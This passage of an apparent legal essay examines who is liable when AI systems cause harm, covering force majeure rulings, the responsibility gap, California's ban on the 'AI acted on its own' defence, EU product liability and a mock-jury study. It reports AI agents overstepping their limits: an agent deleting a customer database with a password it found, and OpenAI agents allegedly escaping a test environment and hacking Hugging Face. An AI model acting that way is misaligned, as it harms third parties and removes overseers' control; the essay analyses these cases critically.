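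The Court of Justice of the EU's *A lightning strike to an aircraft may constitute an extraordinary circumstance* (2025) concerns something much closer to an act of God. Lightning struck an Austrian Airlines aircraft before it landed in Iași, Romania, and mandatory safety inspections then kept it from making its next flight, so a passenger reached Vienna more than seven hours late. The court held that the strike and the inspections together could excuse the airline, partly because airlines should have no incentive to put punctuality before safety. An English county court had decided in 2016 that lightning was part of flying, so even lightning isn't obviously an outside event.

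None of these rulings concerned AI, but they suggest some comparisons. The right-hand column below is an analogy, and courts might not accept it.

| Cause of the disruption | Can it excuse the airline? | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| An engine part fails unexpectedly | No | A company's AI agent makes an error of a familiar kind |
| The airport's fuel system breaks down | Yes | A cloud service shared by many companies goes down |
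| A hidden design defect affects every aircraft of a type | Yes | The developer discovers a previously unknown fault in every copy of a model |
| A terminal's computers crash | Yes | A system that another company runs stops working |
| Lightning leads to mandatory inspections | Yes | An outside attack leads a regulator to order safety checks |

Even if a software failure counts as force majeure, the airline must show that it took reasonable measures, such as rerouting its passengers promptly. It does not have to make what the court calls "intolerable" sacrifices.

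The first and third rows are hard to tell apart for AI. An engine part and a flawed design both come from a supplier, so a company can't call a failure external merely because it bought the AI from somebody else. The distinction depends on whether the fault was a normal hazard of using the product or a hidden defect that its users could not have known about. Developers and researchers have publicly reported that AI models make things up and sometimes ignore instructions, so a deployer that met one of these errors would be in roughly KLM's position.

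The airline rulings also show that an event can be external to one company and still result from another's decision. Somebody designed Finnair's fuel gauge, and somebody was responsible for the fuel system in Lisbon. When a court excuses the airline, it decides only that the airline need not pay this compensation, so someone may still be responsible for the failure.

### One faulty update, seen by two companies

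The CrowdStrike outage raised the same issue on a much larger scale. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company sent its customers a defective update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel (Stempel, 2025, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*).

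The update came from outside Delta, but the encyclopedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike* says that the US Transportation Department classed the resulting delays and cancellations as a "controllable" event, making the airline responsible for them. Other airlines had received the same update and recovered sooner. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of help. Their argument resembles the reasoning in the bank cases, where a real outside cause did not excuse a delay longer than the cause could explain.

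The department later closed its investigation of Delta without seeking penalties. Shepardson reports in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* that a spokesperson cited prompt refunds, adequate help with baggage and appropriate assistance for passengers with disabilities. Delta's statement referred to "catastrophic circumstances", but the department's stated reasons concern how the airline treated its passengers and don't amount to a finding that the cancellations were beyond Delta's control.

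CrowdStrike can hardly call its own update an outside event, and it doesn't do so in its securities filings. CrowdStrike (2026) calls the outage the "July 19 Incident", which sounds like an impersonal event, but states in the same passage that the company released an update that "resulted in system crashes". Its dispute with Delta is about how careless CrowdStrike was and how much it owes. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrowed claim of fraud. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that Delta would lose or recover no more than "single-digit millions of dollars".

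The case has not yet reached trial. According to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026, discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, was still under way. Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike for negligence, but a federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, affirmed the dismissal on 20 May 2026 without giving reasons. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, in January 2026 a court also dismissed a shareholders' suit over the company's public statements. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Atlanta allowed a proposed class action against Delta to proceed, brought by passengers who say the airline wrongly refused them full refunds.

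These cases do not appear to have produced a ruling on whether the outage was beyond anyone's control, but they show that the strength of the excuse depends heavily on who offers it. CrowdStrike decided to release the update, and Delta had no part in writing it. But how long Delta's flights stayed disrupted may have depended partly on decisions Delta had made about its systems years before.

### AI contracts and foreseeable mistakes

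Contracts for AI and other online services commonly excuse a party for failures caused by events beyond its reasonable control. Such a clause easily covers a flood at a data centre, but it fits a false answer or a destructive command much less well, because the developer trained the model, tested it and decided to release it. A model that deletes the wrong files is also running as usual, so the damage comes from its operation and not from a failure to perform, such as an outage caused by a power cut.

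If a developer warns its customers that a model can make mistakes, it can later argue that they accepted the risk. But the warning also makes it harder for the developer to argue that the mistakes were unforeseeable, which weakens a claim of force majeure.

A force majeure clause affects only the duties in its own contract. Suppose a retailer uses an AI service to process orders, and the provider has a valid excuse for an outage. The retailer may be unable to recover its losses from the provider but still be liable to its customers, whose contracts may contain a narrower clause or none. To be excused, the retailer would have to show that the outage was an outside event for it too, and that it had a reasonable plan for coping without the service.

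No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI system's error counts as force majeure. That defence would differ from claiming that "the AI acted on its own", which California now bars as a defence, because an AI can act without anyone's instruction and still be within the control of the company that chose its permissions.

### When a state's weapon makes the mistake

Albader has worked out the argument about AI mistakes most fully for war, asking whether a state could plead force majeure if a fully autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, malfunctioned and began killing civilians. The articles on state responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, require an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible, not just harder, for the state to meet its obligation.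 A state also cannot plead force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation or if it assumed the risk.

Albader argues that a plea of force majeure should always fail when an autonomous weapon malfunctions or is hijacked. Malfunctions are foreseeable because states already know that these weapons can go wrong. In 2007, for example, a semi-autonomous weapon of the South African armed forces malfunctioned and killed and wounded several soldiers. Hijacking is also foreseeable because states know that hackers may take over any computer system. Albader adds that a malfunction isn't beyond a state's control, because the state chose to deploy the weapon.

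Material impossibility is the element that a state might be able to prove, for instance if it could not regain control of a hijacked weapon. Albader thinks the plea would still fail, because a state that deploys such a weapon assumes the risk. The essay compares this with the treaty on damage caused by space objects, under which a state must pay for any damage on the ground caused by an object it launches, even if the state was not at fault.

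The argument that choosing to deploy a weapon always puts its malfunctions within the state's control seems too broad. Albader mentions a United Nations study that recognized a possible case of force majeure when a military aircraft in unavoidable distress accidentally releases its bombs. The argument would rule out that case, because the state also chose to fly the aircraft and load it with bombs.

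The argument from assumed risk is stronger, but it is partly a proposal. States accepted absolute liability for space objects by signing a treaty, whereas Albader has to infer their acceptance for autonomous weapons from the decision to deploy them, and calls for a framework that would make it explicit. The practical reason for such a framework is persuasive. A system that adapts as it operates is harder to predict, so if unpredictability were an excuse, states would be responsible for less as their weapons became more autonomous. The same excuse would give a company a reason to choose an AI agent with free access to its systems over a tightly restricted one.

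Much of the disagreement over foreseeability is about how narrowly to describe the event. There may be no engineer who predicted that a weapon would attack a funeral procession because the light confused its sensor, but everyone had in mind the danger that it would attack the wrong people. A party seeking an excuse will naturally prefer the narrow description, and its opponent the broad one. Albader uses the broad one throughout, and the Court of Justice did something similar in *van der Lans* when it treated the failure of two particular components as an instance of parts wearing out. Port City's opponent won with a narrower description, since the Tenth Circuit asked what the bank could have expected from this breakdown on that Monday, with a repair apparently on its way.

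### Was the deleted database an outside event?

The firm whose AI agent erased its customer records would have a weak case under any of these tests. Suppose a customer sues because the firm had promised to keep the records available. Under the Montana test, the firm could show a cause for the failure, but it would struggle to show that the cause was beyond its control, since it let the agent work where the agent could find the password. Proving diligence would be even harder, because the firm kept no second copy elsewhere.

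*Port City* is the firm's best comparison. American National could not repair its rented computer, just as the firm could not retrain the agent's model. But the bank had arranged a backup in advance, and its staff used it on the first night. The firm would have to point to a similar precaution. It would also have to explain what it did in the hours after the deletion, and a witness who knew only its normal procedures might not help it any more than the vice-president helped Miners Bank.

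Under the European test, using the agent to repair the firm's own software looks like part of its normal activity, and the failure began inside its own systems. The firm's position is therefore similar to KLM's. It could become more like Finnair's if the agent's maker later admitted a hidden defect, such as a fault that made every copy of the agent ignore the limits its users had set. In the invented case, however, the firm had set no effective limit for the agent to ignore. Even if there were a hidden defect, the lack of a second copy would still matter, because the firm must also have taken reasonable measures.

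If a flood had destroyed the data centre that held the records, the event would plainly have come from outside, much as it did for First Wyoming Bank, but a court would still want to know why the only copy was in that building.

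## Can a defendant escape liability by saying the AI acted on its own?

The firm with the deleted database would struggle to present its loss as an outside event, but it could try machine-agent framing instead. It would admit that its agent erased the records but argue that the agent acted on its own and no person should have to pay. No defendant appears to have won with this argument, and California has barred it since January 2026. A company can still use many of the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system would do.

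### The responsibility gap

The best case for the defence comes from philosophy. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that it is unjust to hold makers or operators responsible for some of what learning machines do. The argument assumes, as most people do, that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.

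With an ordinary machine, this condition settles who is responsible. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine doesn't behave as specified, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

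Sometimes nobody has enough control to be held responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks we would hold nobody responsible, and society would bear the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents.

The next step in the argument is that learning machines make this exception common. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. If it keeps learning after release, earlier test results may no longer apply. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, and a software agent may make them where its creator can't see them or step in.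 The makers thus gradually lose control to the machine and its surroundings. The operators don't gain this control, because they can't predict the machine either.

Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings and that nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. People are harmed in both cases, but nobody had enough control to be responsible, a problem Matthias calls the responsibility gap. Matthias adds that we can't realistically give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap.

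The argument only partly fits current AI. Developers still can't reliably predict what a language model will do from its weights. But they train and test a version before releasing it, and most language models' weights don't change during use, so the point about machines that change after testing applies less. Agents still encounter new files, tools and instructions in use, any of which can lead to behaviour that never occurred in testing.

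### Releasing the system is also a choice

A common reply is that the maker controls whether to release the system, so a company that releases something it can't predict can answer for that decision. Matthias anticipates this in a footnote, conceding that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not properly advertise the danger, but calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

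A decision can lead to harm without being a bad decision. Another of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsies where no experienced pathologist is available. Its programmers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this also makes it give more false alarms. The decision to release the system therefore contributes to the fear and expense that false alarms cause healthy patients. Yet if patients are much better off with the system than with no diagnosis, and its limits are known beforehand, the decision was a good one, and pointing to it does not establish fault.

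The reply is much stronger when the company could have used the same system more safely. There are usually options between accepting a machine's errors and doing without the machine, though Matthias writes as if society had to choose one or the other. The firm in the database case could have kept the password from its agent or stored a second copy of the records elsewhere without predicting the deletion. The elevator's manufacturer could have added a button that overrides whatever the elevator has learned.

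Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular elevator will. That is true, but people rarely have guarantees when they choose precautions. Suppose a company knows that its agent runs a destructive command in one out of ten thousand tasks. If customers give the agent a million tasks, the company should expect about a hundred such commands, although it can't say which tasks will produce them. Surely the company knows enough that doing nothing would be careless.

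A company that decides to release a system is therefore answerable for the precautions it could reasonably have taken. But that decision doesn't show that anyone is to blame when the company took those precautions and the system still did harm in a way nobody expected. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, a doctoral thesis by Porter (2021), examines this hard case.

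### Paying without being at fault

Even in the hard case, the victim may be entitled to money. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Whether people had control helps explain when it is fair to blame them, but the law often makes people pay when they are not to blame. Examples include strict liability and vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Like some AI systems, employees learn as they work and do things their employer could not have predicted.

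If no company pays for an accident, the victim usually bears the cost. A company that sells or uses an AI system can insure itself, include the cost in its prices and look for ways to make the system safer. Matthias accepts that society may use insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Strict liability can also spread that cost, starting with the company's insurer.

However, strict liability can discourage makers from offering useful products. If the maker of the cancer detector had to pay for every false alarm, it might withdraw the detector from the places that have no pathologist, leaving patients whose cancers it would have found worse off. Lawmakers often respond by limiting strict liability to defective products, which brings back some of the questions about what a reasonable maker would have done.

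### A chatbot's promise and a false summary

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada later refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees.

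The ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, is famous for rejecting the idea that a chatbot could be "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's rule, repeats a BBC report that attributes these words to the airline, but they were the tribunal's summary of what the airline's position amounted to. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and had not explained why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers replied that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

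*Moffatt* is weak authority for a general rule. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and the airline barely argued the point. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the decision rests on the airline's carelessness. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence because it had taken more care, not because the chatbot was a separate person.

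A German court went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that the summaries mixed up two Munich publishing companies with disreputable companies and falsely linked them to scams. On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for the false statements and issued an interim injunction, temporarily forbidding Google to repeat them.

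German courts had long protected search engines from direct liability for content on other people's websites. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why the court refused to extend that protection to Google's AI summaries. The summaries used the system's own wording, they included claims that appeared in no source, and treating them as search results would have left people harmed by such falsehoods without a legal remedy. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

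In the first two of these reasons, the court used the system's autonomy as an argument for liability. Google's system had produced claims that nobody had written before, which Matthias might have taken as a reason to hold nobody responsible. The court took this as a reason to hold Google responsible, because if no other website had made the claims, they had to be Google's. In the third reason, the court chose to close the responsibility gap. It counted the lack of any other remedy in favour of making Google liable, instead of first finding someone who controlled the statement and then deciding who was liable.

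Both companies also argued that readers could have checked the information. Air Canada said Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated after the ruling that "people can dig deeper and verify", an argument the court had already dismissed. Being able to check would have helped the publishers little, because they were not the ones reading the summaries.

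The Munich decision is provisional, and in June Google was preparing to appeal it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. An order to stop repeating a statement also requires less of a company than an order to pay damages, and a court may be more willing to issue the first kind without proof of carelessness.

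Plaintiffs sometimes try to prove that an AI system's falsehood was a human decision. In the United States, Starbuck sued Google over statements by its AI, alleging that the company had deliberately built a bias against him into the model. He said the chatbot had generated this explanation itself. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 the judge, Adams, called the theory "sensational" but refused to disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. Chatbots often give false explanations of their own behaviour, so its output is weak evidence of what Google's engineers did. But the case shows that an outsider may have little other evidence when the defendant holds the records of the engineers' decisions.

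One developer has had more success by attributing its AI's actions to the user. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping assistant visits Amazon's website for its users, and obtained an injunction. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. According to Mealey's (2026), the judges held that the user accesses Amazon, and that neither Perplexity nor its assistant does, although they noted the limits of their holding. Treating the assistant as a tool thus protected Perplexity. That reasoning would be much less useful to a company whose agent did something no user had asked for.

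### What California forbids

In California, a defendant may not argue that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature banned this defense before any defendant had won with it. The ban, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, came from a bill called AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and it defines "artificial intelligence" to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect the world.

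Under the rule, a defendant may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the fault of any other person or entity. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's facts are correct.

These exceptions, which protect evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, match the objections that business groups raised. The California Senate Judiciary Committee examined an earlier version without them. TechNet, a technology lobby, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood why legislators wanted to bar the autonomy argument, but feared that courts would also exclude this evidence.

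With those exceptions, the rule is modest. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said the bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case. They still have to prove every element of their claim, such as carelessness in a negligence suit. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence, and *Moffatt* was its only example of an attempt. Supporters replied that companies could spend decades testing the defence in court and that it was better to rule it out at once.

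### How the defence could return

Suppose a customer in California sues the firm for carelessly losing their records. The firm's lawyers have several arguments to choose from.

| The firm's argument | Position under the California rule |
|---|---|
| "The agent deleted the records on its own, so we are not liable" | Barred |
| "No reasonable firm would have expected an agent to delete a database while fixing a login fault" | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
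| "The server failed an hour later and would have destroyed the records anyway" | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| "The agent's maker knew of a dangerous defect and did not tell us" | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |
| "The agent's choice was so unexpected that it broke the link between our conduct and the loss" | Unclear |

The first two arguments describe the same deletion but differ in what the firm has to show. Under the barred argument, once the court accepts that the agent acted alone, nobody needs to ask what the firm did. Under the argument about foreseeability, the customer can ask what the firm knew about such agents, whether it read the maker's warnings, and why the agent could get the password.

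The customer would describe the danger broadly, as an AI agent damaging data it can reach, while the firm would describe it narrowly, as this agent finding this password during this task. The same disagreement arose with force majeure. American negligence law generally favours the broad description, because the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not exactly how it comes about. News of earlier accidents, such as an agent's deletion of PocketOS's live database in April 2026, would make it harder for another company to call a similar deletion unimaginable.

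The last argument in the table is the most likely to cause trouble. In American law, a later event that is independent and sufficiently unexpected can be a "superseding cause", which releases a careless defendant from liability. If a firm leaves a gate open and a stranger commits an extraordinary crime inside, the firm may not have to pay. A lawyer could compare the AI agent to that stranger. The rule allows evidence about causation, but this argument comes very close to claiming that the AI autonomously caused the harm, which the rule forbids. To give the rule some effect, a court would probably have to hold that a defendant's own AI can't be a superseding cause. Otherwise any defendant could make the barred argument under another name.

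No court appears to have applied the rule yet, but one may soon have to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The nonprofit's position is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

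According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit cites the new rule to preempt the defense that the agents did the hacking, and argues that OpenAI both developed and deployed them. That seems right, and it distinguishes the case from Perplexity's, because no outside customer had directed these agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

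The suit also shows the rule's limits. The nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which applies to someone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else's system to be accessed. The rule bars OpenAI from saying that its agents acted alone, but that doesn't prove OpenAI knew what they were doing. The nonprofit may have to show that knowledge of a serious risk is enough, or that the agents' knowledge counts as the company's. The rule also concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents hacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the rule doesn't apply to the nonprofit's suit.

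### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California filed its own suit over the same attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It dismisses talk of "'rogue' AI systems run amok" as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that the attack resulted from OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight and in a flawed, exploitable environment.

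California alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

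These allegations, if true, are a strong answer to Matthias. California agrees that the models "do not behave predictably" and uses this against OpenAI. A developer that knows its agents are unpredictable and sometimes destructive can foresee that they may do something destructive, even if it can't foresee what. Matthias also worried about agents working where their creators cannot observe them, but California alleges that OpenAI could have observed its agents better and did not.

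The state has yet to prove any of this. The count of more than 80 incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them may have been trivial or happened after the attack. Such incidents would not show what OpenAI should have expected in July. Assessing the count requires dates and details, which California accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

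As Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the state was suing only OpenAI, although "every major AI lab" had identified the same problem.

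That last point could help either side. If every major developer has this problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, and courts often consider industry practice when deciding what reasonable care requires. But a problem that every major developer has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, attributed the failures to OpenAI's decisions when he announced the suit. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes him as rejecting "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". He said that OpenAI had built dangerous models, tested them without adequate controls and failed to contain them. The court will have to decide whether the evidence supports each of these allegations.

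### Liability for defects in Europe, shared fault in Colorado

The European Union has moved further away from requiring proof of fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

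The directive deals with Matthias's problem almost directly. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. On this view, the manufacturer is responsible for the galloping robot pet because it built the pet to find new ways of walking.

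It also helps victims who cannot see inside the system. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant refuses, they must presume that the product was defective. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. American plaintiffs can also demand documents, but California's new rule on AI does not give plaintiffs there these presumptions.

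Manufacturers in Europe can also argue that a defect was unforeseeable, but the defence is narrower. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder than proving that the manufacturer itself did not expect the defect. EU countries may remove this defence in some circumstances.

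The directive would probably do little for the victims of the deleted database. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes. The firm could not claim for its business records, and its customers might not be able to either, since the firm used those records for its business. Claims under the directive would also be mainly against the agent's maker, while the firm that left the password within reach would usually face claims under ordinary national law.

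Colorado's 2026 rule divides fault between the developer and the deployer, which suits cases in which both made mistakes. For example, a developer may have sold a flawed hiring system, and an employer may have used it for jobs it was never meant to assess. Because the rule has no obvious way to assign fault to the AI itself, neither company gains by blaming the AI, though each gains by blaming the other.

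Under the European directive, when several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then settle the shares among themselves. If each company pays only its own share, as in Colorado, a victim may have to sue each one and may lose part of the money if one is bankrupt. A small deployer would still have good reason to prefer Colorado's approach, since it would not have to pay for a large developer's mistake and then try to recover the money.

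### Objections to wider liability

Two technology industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed even California's limited rule. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, they called the bill premature and said it would stifle innovation and increase liability. The bill was premature in one sense, since nobody had won with the defence it removed. But for the same reason, removing the defence probably would not increase liability by much. The objection about liability is stronger against rules like the European one, which can make a company pay damages even if it was careful.

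Liability based on foreseeability may also discourage companies from warning about dangers. California supports its case by pointing out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A lawyer might conclude that a company should publish fewer warnings and do less to look for dangers, so that it can later say it did not know. Courts can reduce this incentive by asking what a reasonable developer would have known instead of what the defendant wrote down. But what a reasonable developer would know also depends on what companies choose to publish.

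American courts may avoid some of these difficulties by treating AI systems as products. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. In 2025 the judge allowed it to proceed and accepted that an AI system can be a product, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* by the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group. If the system is a product, a plaintiff can point to a defect in its design. Whether a chatbot's words are a product or a service is still disputed, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes, and the answer affects whether strict product liability applies.

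Several senators from both parties want to go further. In September 2026, they proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents.

Matthias's argument is stronger against criminal liability. A company can insure against damages, and paying them need not imply guilt. A criminal conviction is a form of blame, and it usually requires intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. If a developer took reasonable precautions and its agent still hacked a hospital, punishing the developer's staff would be unjust for the reasons Matthias gives. Criminal charges would be more appropriate if managers had seen agents escape and continued the tests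 anyway. Liability is also harder to justify for ordinary users, who often know much less than the developer about what a model can do.

An AI system could be held liable only if the law gave it some of a person's legal status. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has come closest to considering this. In July 2026, its officials announced a plan for a new legal structure, the AIC. According to Claims Journal, it would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. A victim could then presumably sue the AI-run firm. Whether that helped would depend on how much money the firm had and whether the people who set it up had to pay any shortfall.

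## Where does the machine's share of fault go when a jury cannot assign it?

An AI system is not a legal person in American law, so a jury dividing fault for an accident into percentages can't assign any to the system. A juror who blames the system has to assign its share to a company, a user or the victim instead, and that choice affects who pays. In a mock-jury experiment from November 2026, participants often assigned it to the user or the victim. How often this was unfair depends on who one thinks should have borne the share.

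Actual verdicts can't show where the machine's share goes because they give only the final percentages. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone, looked for it on the floor, ran a stop sign and hit a parked car. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Some jurors may have blamed Autopilot itself and added its share to McGee's, to Tesla's or to both, but the verdict would not show it. The case is on appeal, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's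 *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

### Dividing the fault twice

Nguyen and colleagues had mock jurors divide fault twice, first with the AI among the parties who could be assigned a share and then without it. The jurors were 199 Americans recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers taught them that conduct counts as legal fault only if a reasonably careful person would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened without the conduct, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

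Each participant judged two of four invented cases, each involving a $100,000 loss. In one, a scammer fakes an influencer's kidnapping with a fan's cloned recordings of her voice. In another, a man with kidney disease follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In a third, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.

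The remaining case resembles the deleted customer database. Mr V, who owns an electronics store, shares a server with Mr U, who owns a restaurant. Mr V manages the server and has ignored two emails recommending backups. Mr U gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that Mr V's data is also on the server. The AI finds the server full and deletes old records without asking. Most of them are Mr V's. In every case the victim sues both the user and the deployer, a company that also developed the AI.

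In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third phase, they learned how the law turns fault into damages and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each defendant might have to pay and what the victim could recover. The survey reminded participants of their earlier answers, so their changes were probably deliberate.

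Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed this. These two participants would presumably disagree about who should take over the machine's share.

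### Two measures of leakage

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of fault moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure it against two baselines. In the formulas below, *a* is the AI's share in the first phase, and D₁ and D₂ are the deployer's shares before and after the AI is removed from the list.

Absolute leakage = *a* − (D₂ − D₁)

Proportional leakage = 100 × D₁ ÷ (100 − *a*) − D₂

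Absolute leakage measures how far the deployer's gain falls short of the AI's whole share, on the assumption that the deployer should take over all of it. Proportional leakage measures how far the deployer's new share falls below the share it would have if the three remaining shares were scaled up in proportion to total 100, on the assumption that participants should reassign fault this way.

Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked novel in the same way at first: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then did different things with the AI's 15%.

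| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | About 0 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

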